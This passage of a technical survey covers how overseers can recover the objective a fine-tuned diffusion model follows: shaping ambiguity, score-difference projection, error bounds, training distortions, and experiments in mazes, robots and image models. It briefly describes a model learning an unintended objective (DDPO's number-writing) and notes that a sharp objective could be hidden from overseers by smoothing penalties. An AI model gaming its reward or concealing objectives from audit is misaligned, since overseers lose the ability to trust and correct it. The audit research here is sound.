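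A robot with two rooms is enough to see what the offset hides. In each room it can stay or cross to the other one. Let the base policy choose either action half the time, and let $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. Here are three rewards:

| The robot earns | Left room, stay | Left room, cross | Right room, stay | Right room, cross | Value of being in the right room, minus the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
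| 1 for each step that ends in the right room | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 for each step that begins in the right room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 for entering the right room, −2 for leaving it | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

All three rewards produce the same policy, which chooses the right room 73% of the time from either room. An overseer would correctly find that heading for the right room has a $Q$ one point higher than heading for the left. But the overseer couldn't tell whether being in the right room is good, because the three rewards don't even give it the same sign.

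The rewards differ by *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the agent leaves a state, it loses whatever it gained by entering. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that changing the reward in this way never changes which policies are optimal, in any environment with the same discount factor. Setting $\Phi$ to −2 in the right room and 0 in the left turns the first reward in the table into the second. Using 2 instead of −2 turns it into the third.

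Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much the reward can vary for a given policy when training also rewards randomness (entropy regularisation). For any choice of state values, exactly one reward fits both the policy and those values. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers. In the two-room case, these are a constant added everywhere and the difference in $\Phi$ between the rooms.

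Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the next state too. If an action can lead to several states, redistributing reward among them can leave the average reward and the policy unchanged. They prove that shaping and this redistribution account for all the ambiguity in an entropy-regularised policy. Ambiguity also remains for planners that model whole trajectories, such as Diffuser, because even the exact total reward of every possible trajectory determines the rewards of single steps only up to shaping.

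Image generators mostly avoid this ambiguity. Denoising is also a sequence of decisions, but undiscounted shaping terms cancel along the path, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting noise. An overseer who wants the reward of the finished image therefore loses nothing.

How much the offset matters for a robot depends on what the overseer does next. Training on any of the three rewards in the same environment with the same discount factor would produce the same policy again. If the overseer raises the discount factor to 0.9, a robot trained on the first reward still chooses the right room 73% of the time, but a robot trained on the second does so 86% of the time, and one trained on the third 55%. Changing the environment can be worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can take any average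 value wherever an action now has different effects.

Training a new policy directly on the fitted energy is even riskier. Ji and colleagues point out that an offset $c(s)$ alone is generally not shaping, because no matching term cancels it at the next step. Suppose the fitted function gives 1 for heading right and 0 for heading left, but adds 10 to both actions in the left room. The function still ranks the actions correctly within each room, but a robot that maximises its discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.5$ heads left from both rooms.

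Additional evidence can determine the offset. Cao and colleagues show that two policies trained on the same reward, but with different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. A second policy trained with a discount factor of 0.9 would be enough to distinguish the three rewards in the table. Cao and colleagues warn that the calculation becomes unstable if the two settings are nearly alike, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that it fails completely when some pair of shaping terms fits both policies. An overseer usually has no second policy to compare with the fine-tuned one.

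Chen and colleagues instead choose an offset. They use the fact that reward is zero in states that end the task, and elsewhere they prefer the offset that keeps the implied rewards small. They would therefore favour the first of the three rewards in the table, whichever one the developers had used. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly gives its guarantees for one least-squares representative of all the rewards that fit. Rules like these select a single reward but don't ensure that it is the one used in training.

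### Score differences that are not gradients

A perfect score is the gradient of a log-probability, so the difference between two perfect scores is also a gradient. Summing that difference from one sample to another gives the same total along every path. The output of an ordinary diffusion network is not constrained to be a gradient, so the total can depend on the path.

Suppose the true reward is flat around some point in two dimensions, but the networks' errors leave a weak swirl in the score difference, $(-0.1y,\ 0.1x)$. Take three samples evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the point. If we compare them by summing the score difference along the straight lines between them, each sample comes out 0.087 better than the one before, including the first compared with the last. Ji and colleagues call these *cyclic preferences*. No reward function can produce them, because every sample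 would have to be better than itself.

Nuti and colleagues deal with this by *projection*. Among all fields that are gradients, or limits of gradients, they look for the one closest to the score difference:

$$h_t = \arg\min_{f}\ \int \bigl\| f(x) - \bigl(s_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x,t)\bigr)\bigr\|^2\,dx$$

Exactly one gradient field is closest to the score difference, provided the squared score difference has a finite integral. A swirl that fades with distance and keeps its circular shape is at right angles to every gradient field, so the projection removes it and returns the flat reward. But the projection can't remove an error that is itself a gradient. If the base network gives dark images a slightly wrong probability, for example, the error looks just like a preference about brightness.

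Nuti and colleagues train the relative reward on noisy versions of sampled data, so their loss depends mainly on errors near those samples, and the choice of data affects which gradient field is closest. If the data lie mostly on one side of a swirl, the best fit there may include a slope. Two overseers with different data may therefore find different rewards in the same pair of models. It is worth reporting the unexplained part of the score difference alongside the reward, since a large remainder suggests that the fit is poor or that no single function explains the difference.

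EnergyFlow's score is always the gradient of its energy, so it cannot contain cycles. Ji and colleagues also prove that, if the network's features are smooth enough, restricting it to gradients tightens a bound on how badly it can generalise. EnergyFlow therefore suits a developer who wants a policy that others can read later, but an overseer who receives an ordinary diffusion model still has to project its score onto a gradient field.

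### Small errors over long distances

For two actions in the same state, Ji and colleagues bound the damage that score errors can do. If the learned score is never off by more than $\eta$, then

$$\bigl|\Delta E_{\text{learned}}(a,a') - \Delta E_{\text{true}}(a,a')\bigr| \le \eta\,\|a-a'\|$$

where $\Delta E$ is the difference in energy between the actions. To see why, walk in a straight line from one action to the other, adding up the score. Each unit of distance adds an error of at most $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and two actions 0.5 apart, the error is at most 0.05, so a true difference of 0.3 keeps its sign and one of 0.03 might not. For a difference between two networks' scores, their two error limits add up.

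The bound is useful for a robot arm whose actions have a handful of coordinates, but of little use for images. If an image has 10,000 values and the score is off by 0.01 in each, the error vector has length 1. Two images that differ by 0.5 in every value are 50 apart, so the bound allows an error of 50 in the log-likelihood ratio. Errors in different directions would probably mostly cancel, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

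Ji and colleagues call the uniform limit $\eta$ a mild assumption because networks with bounded weights change smoothly. But a smooth network can still be inaccurate. Training reduces the average error on the samples used, and a network can be badly wrong elsewhere without a noticeable change in its loss.

This is most serious where the base model has almost no probability. In the bell-curve example, the base model is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the fine-tuned model is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, the reward is $r(x)=x$ and $\alpha=0.5$. In a million samples, the fine-tuned model produces about 32 above 6, while the base model has about one chance in a thousand of producing any. The base network therefore has to extrapolate its score at 6. The correct value is −6. If the network returns −4 instead, the score difference is 0 when it should be 2, and the overseer concludes that the reward is flat in the region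 where fine-tuning pushed the samples. Adding noise brings the two distributions together and makes the networks more reliable, but the reading then describes the value function instead of the reward. Even perfect networks carry no information about the reward of an output that the base model never produces.

An overseer who has only samples from the two models faces a harder version of the problem. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, treat its log-odds as an estimate of the log-likelihood ratio, and take the gradient of that estimate. Xie, Blanchet and Xu (2026) explain in *Sobolev Regularized Score Difference Estimation in Diffusion Models* that a classifier can estimate the ratio accurately and still give a badly wrong gradient. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1.

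Xie and colleagues penalise steep gradients while training the classifier, and prove that the estimate then converges. Their main theorem assumes that both densities stay above some positive number everywhere, which rules out the empty regions just described. For ten-dimensional data and the smoothest densities the theorem covers, halving the guaranteed squared error takes about 40 times as many samples. Their lower bound implies that any method needs at least about 8 times as many in some of these cases. The penalty can also hide a real objective from overseers if that objective acts sharply on a small set of outputs, because it then looks much like the ripples that the penalty smooths away.

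### Training that ends somewhere else

Every method of inferring a reward relies on a *behavioural model*, a rule for how behaviour follows from reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong this rule can be before the inferred reward is wrong as well. The assumed rule for a fine-tuned diffusion model is the exponential tilt. An overseer who has the training code can see how far the real procedure departed from that rule, whereas nobody knows the true rule for people.

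Training without a penalty, as in the original DDPO, leaves no tilt to invert. Suppose a trainer can only move the mean of the bell curve, and uses gradient ascent to raise the expected value of $r(x)=x$. The mean rises for as long as training continues. If the trainer stops when the mean reaches 2, the log-likelihood ratio is $2x-2$, the same as if the trainer had used a penalty with $\alpha=0.5$, but the slope of 2 reflects only how long training lasted and how large its steps were.

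If the reward is instead $-(x-3)^2$, which is highest at 3, training moves the mean toward 3, and stopping when it reaches 2 leaves exactly the same model as before. An overseer would infer a reward that keeps increasing with $x$ and wrongly conclude that 10 is better than 3. This happens partly because the network can't represent anything narrower than the original bell curve. Small adapters also limit what training can express, though less severely.

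**Early stopping** distorts the reading even when the trainer used a penalty. If the target mean is 2 and training ends at 1, the overseer finds half the true slope. If the model learns some properties faster than others, the reading also misstates their relative importance. Suppose the reward values two properties equally, but when training stops, the model has moved all the way to the target on the first and only a quarter of the way on the second. The second property then looks a quarter as important as the first, when it was only harder to learn.

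**GRPO** has a different optimum, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. With very large groups and no clipping, setting the average update to zero gives

$$p^*(x_0\mid c) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0,c)}{\alpha\,\sigma_c}\right)$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the reward for prompt $c$ under the fine-tuned model itself. This is still a tilt, but with a different coefficient for each prompt. Let the reward be $x$, with $\alpha=0.5$, and suppose that one prompt's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and another's 2. An overseer who multiplies the log-likelihood ratio by $\alpha$ finds a slope of 1 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second, although the reward was the same for both. Measuring how widely the recovered reward varies doesn't help, because the division by $\sigma_c$ makes its standard deviation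 1 for every prompt. The overseer can still rank the outputs for each prompt, but can't tell from the two models how the size of the reward differed between prompts.

**Starting noise** can also distort the optimum. If it partly determines the finished sample, its value $V_T$ varies from start to start, and the finished samples no longer follow the tilt. In the bell-curve example, if the starting noise and the finished number have correlation $\rho$, the fine-tuned mean is $2(1-\rho^2)$ instead of 2. At a correlation of 0.7, the overseer recovers about half the slope of the reward. As the correlation approaches 1, the overseer recovers almost none of it, because the model can hardly change the outcome set by the starting noise.

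*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2024) remedies this by training with a memoryless noise schedule, under which $\rho$ is zero. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) explains that only a model trained with this schedule can be sampled correctly with any other schedule, including a deterministic one. A model trained with a different schedule must be sampled with that same schedule, so an overseer who tests it with another sampler may be measuring a different distribution.

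*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports that implementations of the memoryless schedule have to clip it near the starting noise and take smaller steps, and it develops versions of adjoint matching for other schedules. With any schedule, if the sampler is random, an overseer can avoid the bias by comparing only paths that start from the same noise. Each path's log-ratio then contains the same $V_T$, which cancels.

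### The objective the model effectively follows

A good reply to all these departures is that any fine-tuned model that can produce the same outputs as its base model is exactly the ideal tilt for some reward, however the developers trained it. For any chosen value of $\alpha$, that reward is $\alpha$ times the log-likelihood ratio of the two models. Nuti and colleagues similarly define their relative reward as the function that best steers one model toward the other, whether or not anyone trained on it. On this view, the overseer who read $2x-2$ made no mistake about the model. Its outputs differ from the base model's in just that way, and a document stating that the reward peaks at 3 would predict them less well.

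For many purposes, this is the right reward to recover. When DDPO's animal-counting model learned to write numbers in its pictures, the written number became part of the objective it effectively learned, so an overseer who wants to remove that objective has to remove the number-writing too. Skalse and Abate similarly note that a reward inferred to imitate an agent needn't capture the agent's true intentions, but one inferred to understand its motives must.

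An effective reward is weak evidence of a goal, however, because any difference between two models produces one. If fine-tuning accidentally damaged a model's ability to draw hands, the likelihood ratio would favour badly drawn hands, just as it could if bad hands had been the goal. The effective reward also describes only the current model, not what further training would do. The two bell-curve models have identical weights now, but if their developers resumed training, one mean would stop at 3 and the other would keep rising.

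## Experiments that try to recover a known reward

The easiest way to check a recovery method is to train a model on a known objective, apply the method to the model's outputs, and compare the recovered function with the true reward or goal. Nuti et al., Ji et al. and Chen et al. all did this with diffusion models that plan or control movement. Between them, they tested whether the recovered function ranked behaviour correctly and, in harder tests, whether it could be used to steer a model or train a new agent.

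### Getting a number out of a score

Nuti and colleagues represent the relative reward by a small network $\rho$, which takes a noisy sample and its noise level and returns one number. They add noise to clean samples at random levels and fit the gradient of $\rho$ to the score difference between the base model and an expert model (one trained on high-reward behaviour):

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\|\nabla_{x_t}\rho_\theta(x_t,t) - \bigl(s_{\text{expert}}(x_t,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\bigr)\Bigr\|^2$$

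Because the loss contains a gradient, training requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the sample and then with respect to the weights of $\rho$. This is slower than ordinary training but still takes little compute. For a maze task, fitting $\rho$ took about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 24 hours for training a diffusion model.

An overseer who doesn't have the training data can use a second version of the algorithm. It generates samples with both models and, at each denoising step, records the update each model would make to the same noisy sample. The network $\rho$ then learns from the differences between the two models' updates.

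In practice, Nuti and colleagues fitted $\rho$ to the difference between the next samples the models proposed, because this worked slightly better than using the difference between the models' scores. The two differences are proportional at any one noise level, but the factor between them changes with the level. Comparing the size of $\rho$ across noise levels therefore requires correcting for this factor.

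Ji and colleagues avoid the separate fit by having the policy compute the number itself. They start from the network behind Diffusion Policy, a widely used robot controller that denoises short sequences of actions. This network normally outputs a noise estimate for every coordinate of every action. In EnergyFlow, a small extra network instead reduces the original network's final features to a single number, the energy.

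The change didn't harm imitation. On five simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on average and Diffusion Policy in 91.2%. On five Meta-World tasks, EnergyFlow averaged 92.5% and Diffusion Policy 90.7%. The largest gain on RoboMimic was on its hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, where success rose from 77.2% to 84.2%. Both policies used the same main network, so the comparison is a fair test of the energy output. Choosing an action with 20 denoising steps took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.1. A developer would give up little by using a policy that others can inspect later, though good imitation doesn't prove that the energy matches the demonstrators' reward.

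Chen and colleagues infer the reward for a single step from an ordinary diffusion policy. They call their method loop-free because each of its three stages runs only once.

The first stage recovers $Q$. A network $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ learns to match its action gradient to the policy's score, after subtraction of a reference policy's score and multiplication by $\alpha$. A further penalty applies unless each demonstrated action scores higher than slightly altered copies of it by a set margin. With $\hat{Q}$ frozen, another network learns the state value $\hat{V}(s)$, defined as the number that satisfies

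$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{reference}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\hat{Q}(s,a)-\hat{V}(s)}{\alpha}\right)\right] = 1$$

In the second stage, a network $b(s)$ estimates the offset that the score leaves open in each state. For every recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, the networks imply a reward of

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\bigl[\hat{V}(s') + b(s')\bigr]$$

Training keeps these implied rewards small and pushes $\hat{Q}+b$ to zero in states that end the task. It then refits the value network to the corrected $Q$. In the third stage, a final network learns the reward, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, from the recorded moves.

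The margin in the first stage does not follow from the exponential tilt. An expert who follows the tilt will sometimes choose an action a little worse than its neighbours, but the penalty treats every demonstrated action as the best one nearby. The recovered $Q$ therefore depends on this assumption as well as on the score. The assumption is reasonable for a skilled robot operator, but less so for a model trained to keep its outputs varied.

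### Finding the goal and ranking outcomes

In the Maze2D tasks, an agent steers a ball through a maze by accelerating it. For each of four wall layouts, Nuti and colleagues trained a base model on trajectories between random starts and random goals, and eight expert models, each on trajectories to a single fixed goal. They fitted a relative reward to each of the 32 experts five times, with different random seeds.

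To find where a recovered reward was highest, the researchers scored short stretches of trajectory and averaged the scores of all stretches that passed through each cell of the maze. They smoothed the resulting map slightly and counted a run as a success if the map's peak was within one cell of the true goal. Of the 160 runs, 125 (78.12%) succeeded. The rate was 78.75% in the two simpler mazes and 77.50% in the two more complex ones. The result for the complex mazes is stronger because those mazes are larger, so a one-cell margin covers a smaller share of them.

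The reported uncertainty of 6.4 percentage points was calculated as if all 160 runs were independent, but each expert was shared by five runs. If those five always succeeded or failed together, the uncertainty would be about 14 points. Even with that larger uncertainty, the method clearly found goals far more often than chance. It also needed little data, finding the goal in 75% of 24 runs with 10,000 recorded steps instead of 10 million.

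Comparing one place with another was possible only because Diffuser, the planner behind these models, denoises positions together with actions. The score difference therefore includes a direction in which the ball's path should move. A policy that denoises only actions gives no such direction, so the studies by Ji and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which use such policies, have to deal with an unknown offset in every state.

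A peak is only one point of a function, so Nuti and colleagues also checked how well the recovered reward separated whole trajectories. They trained a simple classifier to label a trajectory as base or expert from its reward alone. Its average accuracy was 83.76%, where guessing would give 50%, but accuracy ranged from 65.33% for the worst expert to 97.26% for the best. Some base trajectories head for the expert's goal by chance, so a classifier would mislabel a few even with a perfect reward. Still, an auditor who got the 65% case would learn little from the recovered reward about what the expert prefers, and wouldn't know this without labelled examples.

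Chen and colleagues compared recovered and true rewards most directly, on the same state-action pairs. They used six simulated tasks: three mazes, a kitchen with four things to do, a robotic hand that turns a pen, and a T-shaped block that the agent pushes into place. The linear correlation averaged 0.77 and the rank correlation 0.85. The best averages among the eight other inverse reinforcement learning methods they ran were 0.69 and 0.76.

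A linear correlation of 0.77 means that a straight-line fit to the recovered reward accounts for about 59% of the variation in the true one. The kitchen's correlation of 0.67 corresponds to about 45%. If both rewards followed bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.85 would mean that the recovered reward put about five out of six pairs in the right order. That would be enough to notice that one kind of behaviour earns more reward than another, but it would leave many errors for an optimiser to exploit.

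Different rewards can lead to the same policy, so these correlations also depend on which of them the developers used. In the two-room example, the policy is the same whether the reward is for steps that end in the right room or steps that begin there, yet the two rewards have a correlation of zero over the four combinations of room and action. The rule that keeps implied rewards small would return the first even if the developers had used the second, so a low correlation wouldn't have proved that the method misread the policy. The high correlations that Chen and colleagues found suggest that their rule for choosing the offset suited these six tasks, which is likely when most steps earn little and success earns a lot. An auditor would have to judge whether the rule also suits an unknown reward.

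### Steering and training with the recovered function

Nuti and colleagues prove that if a relative reward matched the score difference perfectly, adding its gradient to the base model at full strength would reproduce the expert's entire denoising process. They tested how close they could get with three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, whose task is to run forward as fast as possible. They trained the base models on recordings of poor controllers and the expert models on recordings of good ones. For comparison, they also steered the same base models with a discriminator, a network of the same design trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones.

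| Base model being steered | Robot | No steering | Discriminator | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, used to fit the reward | HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| | Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| | Walker2D | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Medium, not used to fit the reward | HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| | Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
| | Walker2D | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |

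Steering with the recovered reward raised the score on Walker2D by 36% but barely raised it on HalfCheetah, where it reached 31.65. Janner and colleagues' guided planner scored 88.9 on HalfCheetah when its data included expert runs, which suggests that the recovered reward closed only a small part of the gap to the expert.

The discriminator barely improved the weak models, which fits the warning by Xie and colleagues that a classifier can estimate a likelihood ratio well and still have a poor gradient. Fitting the gradient directly avoided this problem, but the discriminator did slightly better on HalfCheetah with the medium model.

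The recovered rewards also improved base models they had not been fitted to. They improved all three medium models, as well as weak models that the researchers had retrained with new random seeds, where the Walker2D score rose from 30.44 to 42.40. The relative reward had evidently captured something about running that was not specific to one network. If it had mainly corrected the original base network's own errors, it should have been of little use to another base model.

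Steering also required two settings, the guidance scale and the denoising step at which guidance stops. When the researchers varied these, Hopper's score ranged from 19.65 to 25.03, so at bad settings the robot scored lower with the recovered reward than without steering. An overseer trying to discover the objective could not pick good settings by measuring speed, as an experimenter can.

For the mazes, Nuti and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on the recovered rewards, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On average, these agents earned 73.72% as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, while agents that acted at random earned almost nothing. They earned about 80% in the two simpler mazes and about 67% in the more complex ones. The recovered rewards located the goal correctly at nearly the same rate in both groups, so locating the goal was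 evidently not enough. An agent in a large maze also needs a reward that guides it along the way, and errors in that guidance do more harm there.

Ji and colleagues encountered the offset when they used EnergyFlow's energy as a reward to train agents on two RoboMimic tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg and passing a hammer between two robot arms. When the reward was the raw energy with its sign reversed (since low energy marks preferred actions), the agents improved at first but stopped improving well short of success. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the unknown offset in each state and to the way the raw energy can reward an agent for staying in familiar states instead of completing the task.

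Their remedy, *centring*, subtracts the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = -E(s,a) + \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} E(s,a_j), \qquad a_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Any offset shared by all actions in a state appears in both terms and cancels. In the earlier two-room example, an extra 10 for both actions in the left room made the robot go left. Subtracting each room's average leaves 0.5 for heading right and −0.5 for heading left in both rooms, so the robot goes right.

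With centring, agents on both tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on a detailed, hand-designed reward. Agents did best with the centred energy plus a simple bonus for completing the task, but an overseer who does not know the task could not add that bonus.

There is a good theoretical reason to subtract something in each state, but it calls for a different quantity. If the overseer subtracts the state's soft value $V(s)$ from $Q(s,a)$, the result is

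$$Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

This is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, so training on it in the same environment leads to the same policy. The average over random actions generally differs from $V(s)$, so this guarantee does not cover centring, and the evidence that centring works comes from experiments on two tasks. The first stage of Chen and colleagues' method does compute the quantity the guarantee covers, because any offset in $\hat{Q}$ also appears in $\hat{V}$ and cancels when $\hat{V}$ is subtracted.

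The noise level at which the energy is read also affected the results. On the nut-and-peg task, success after training was 95.3% when the reward came from almost noiseless actions and 72.6% when it came from the middle of the noise schedule. A decline is expected, since at higher noise the energy describes an average over many possible actions. But success had already fallen to 88.4% at a setting with only about 6% more noise than the best one. Such a small change in noise can hardly explain a seven-point drop, and some of the drop probably reflects variation between training runs.

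Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the offset by leaving out their second stage. The recovered rewards became worse on every kind of task they tried, including the mazes, the kitchen, the pen and the block. Together with the centring result, this is good evidence that the offset is a practical problem when training on a recovered reward.

Their method also needs enough expert demonstrations. Performance fell when they used half of the demonstrations and fell further with a quarter. It was also generally weaker when they replaced the diffusion policy with a flow matching policy trained for the same number of passes through the data. The formulas that convert a velocity into a score are exact, so the flow matching policy was probably less accurate after the same amount of training, which would make the score used to recover the reward less accurate too.

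### What changes when the answer is unknown

These robot models learned from demonstrations, without reward fine-tuning, which made comparison with a true reward simpler than it would be in many audits. The demonstrators in the maze went to the goal, so the model effectively followed the objective the experimenters intended. Reward fine-tuning can make the intended and learned objectives differ, as it did in DDPO's animal-counting model. A method that correctly identified the objective such a model follows would score badly against the reward its developers intended.

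The training history could also make recovery easier. Nuti and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets, and each model had its own errors. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and probably keeps many of the same errors, which cancel in the score difference. But fine-tuning with a strong KL penalty may change the score so little that the remaining errors hide the change. The maze results can't show which effect is larger.

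In these experiments, only Nuti and colleagues subtracted one trained diffusion model from another. EnergyFlow has no base model. Chen and colleagues allow for one in their theory, but in practice they suggest a simple reference policy, such as choosing uniformly among the possible actions. The rewards recovered by both methods therefore describe everything the policy does, including the demonstrators' habits. An overseer of a fine-tuned model usually wants to know what fine-tuning added, and finding that out also requires an accurate base score.

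Knowing the objective in advance also helped the experimenters decide how to inspect the recovered reward. Nuti and colleagues could draw the reward for a maze as a map because they knew that the objective was a location. The recovered reward is itself a neural network that takes a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations and returns a number. An overseer who didn't know the objective would have to form hypotheses about this network and test them, as with any other network, although a function with a single output is much easier to test than a model that produces whole trajectories. Most of the tasks also had one clear purpose, such as reaching a point or running forward, and a mixture of several objectives would be harder to recognise.

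Black and colleagues' file-size models would make a cleaner test, because the base model is publicly available and anyone can compute the true reward of any image exactly. An experimenter could fit a relative reward to the score difference, use it to rank images that neither model had generated, and compare the ranking with the images' file sizes. File size depends on detail throughout the picture, so it would be much harder to recover than a point in a maze.

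### Image models

Nuti and colleagues applied their algorithm to a large image model, Stable Diffusion, with Safe Stable Diffusion as the expert. They generated images from 4,703 prompts that tend to make the ordinary model produce inappropriate images, and fitted a reward network to the differences between the two models. On held-out images, the recovered reward separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. The highest-scoring images in each batch were generally harmless, while the lowest-scoring ones typically contained violent, hateful or otherwise disturbing material.

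Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights as Stable Diffusion. Its developers changed only the sampling loop, which steers each image away from a set of undesirable concepts as well as toward the user's prompt. The score difference in this experiment is therefore a guidance term, and the reward network learned a scalar version of that term rather than a safety objective trained into the weights. Anyone with the sampling code could have read the term directly or switched it off.

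The experiment is still useful evidence about scale, because it shows that a small network can summarise a score difference between two image generators with 859 million parameters after less than an hour of training on one graphics processor. But shared weights made the task easier, because both samplers start from the same network's prediction and any error in it cancels exactly. The accuracy figure measures how well the reward distinguishes the two samplers, which isn't quite the same as measuring harm, since a systematic difference in colour or composition could also raise it. The example images suggest that the reward responded to harmful content, but they don't show how consistently.

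In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose weights developers had changed by training on human preferences. They estimated each model's implicit reward from differences in denoising loss. Using 5,000 pairs of images that the model had not generated, each with a known human preference, they counted how often the preferred image had the higher implicit reward. They also measured how often each model's own images beat those of the original model according to PickScore, a network trained to predict human preferences.

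| Training method | Own images beat the original model's (PickScore) | Implicit reward picks the preferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released version | 77.76% | 48.26% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released version | 80.84% | 50.68% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 79.96% | 50.72% |
| DSPO | 81.44% | 51.30% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 89.96% | 60.12% |

The first four models produced better pictures than the original model about four times out of five, but their implicit rewards were nearly useless for choosing between other pictures. The ideal theory fails here, which is most surprising for Diffusion-DPO because it trains the implicit reward directly.

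The measurement may be part of the explanation. Kang and colleagues define the implicit reward at a single noise level, and averaging over many levels and draws of noise might reveal a preference that this test missed. But the same test gave 60.12% for their own version of Diffusion-DPO, so it can detect a strong enough preference. They also observe that ordinary Diffusion-DPO often changes pictures only subtly. A slight shift at each step could add up to a visibly better picture over a whole sampling run but be too small to detect in one comparison.

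Kang and colleagues found that implicit rewards are much smaller at high noise, where the model determines what a picture contains, than at low noise, where it fills in texture. An overseer who adds up the implicit rewards across noise levels will therefore mostly measure preferences about texture. Two of the changes Kang and colleagues made to training compensate for this by sampling high-noise steps more often and giving the rewards at those steps more weight.

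Their third change complicates an audit. The reference model starts as the original model, and during training they repeatedly replace it with a copy of the current model, until the reference has moved a set distance from the original. This lets the model change more and accounts for most of the improvement in its pictures. But the final model has then been trained against several reference models, so no single value of $\alpha$ relates it to the original. An overseer who has only the original and final weights can still compute a likelihood ratio, but it isn't the one used in the last stage of training.

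## Sampling experiments that combine the two models

An overseer who has both models can control how strongly an objective acts without first recovering it as a function. The score difference is already a correction to the base model's score, so the sampler can multiply it by any number before adding it back:

$$s_w(x_t,t) = s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + w\,\bigl[s_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t,t) - s_{\text{base}}(x_t,t)\bigr]$$

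This is the formula for classifier-free guidance, with the fine-tuned model in place of the conditional prediction. The sampler runs the base model at $w=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $w=1$. Values in between weaken the effect of fine-tuning, and values above 1 exaggerate it.

The overseer doesn't need the reward, the KL coefficient or any training data, and doesn't have to fit anything. When Nuti and colleagues steered a base model with a relative reward, the small network they had fitted captured only part of what made the expert better. The raw score difference contains the whole difference between the two models, so $w=1$ reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, including its swirls and errors.

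### Why w acts like a change in the KL coefficient

For an ideally fine-tuned model, the score difference is $\nabla V_t/\alpha$, and at zero noise $V_0$ is the reward itself. The combined score there is

$$s_w = s_{\text{base}} + \frac{w}{\alpha}\nabla r = s_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{\alpha/w}\nabla r$$

A model trained with the KL coefficient $\alpha/w$ would have the same score. The corresponding statement about probabilities is

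$$p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-w}\;p_{\text{fine-tuned}}^{\,w} \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\alpha/w}\right)$$

Setting $w=2$ should therefore act like halving the KL coefficient $\alpha$, and $w=0.5$ like doubling it. In the earlier example with a linear reward, the fine-tuned model is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, and halving $\alpha$ moves the mean to 4. The combined score at $w=2$ is $-(x-4)/(1+v)$ at noise variance $v$, which is the exact score for $\mathcal{N}(4,1)$ at every noise level.

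### Reinforcement Learning Guidance

Jin and colleagues call this way of sampling Reinforcement Learning Guidance. They applied it to publicly released models that other groups had fine-tuned, using 20 sampling steps and no further training. One was a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO to write requested text inside pictures. For this model, accuracy measures how closely the text in the picture matches the requested text, letter by letter.

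| $w$ | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 1 (fine-tuned model) | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

Changing $w$ can weaken or strengthen the effect of fine-tuning, but not in proportion to $w$. At $w=0.4$ the model keeps about 70% of the accuracy it gained from fine-tuning, so an overseer who expected this setting to remove most of the effect would be wrong. Raising $w$ from 1 to 2.8 lowers the aesthetic score as much as fine-tuning did, but adds only 0.044 to accuracy, compared with 0.343 from fine-tuning.

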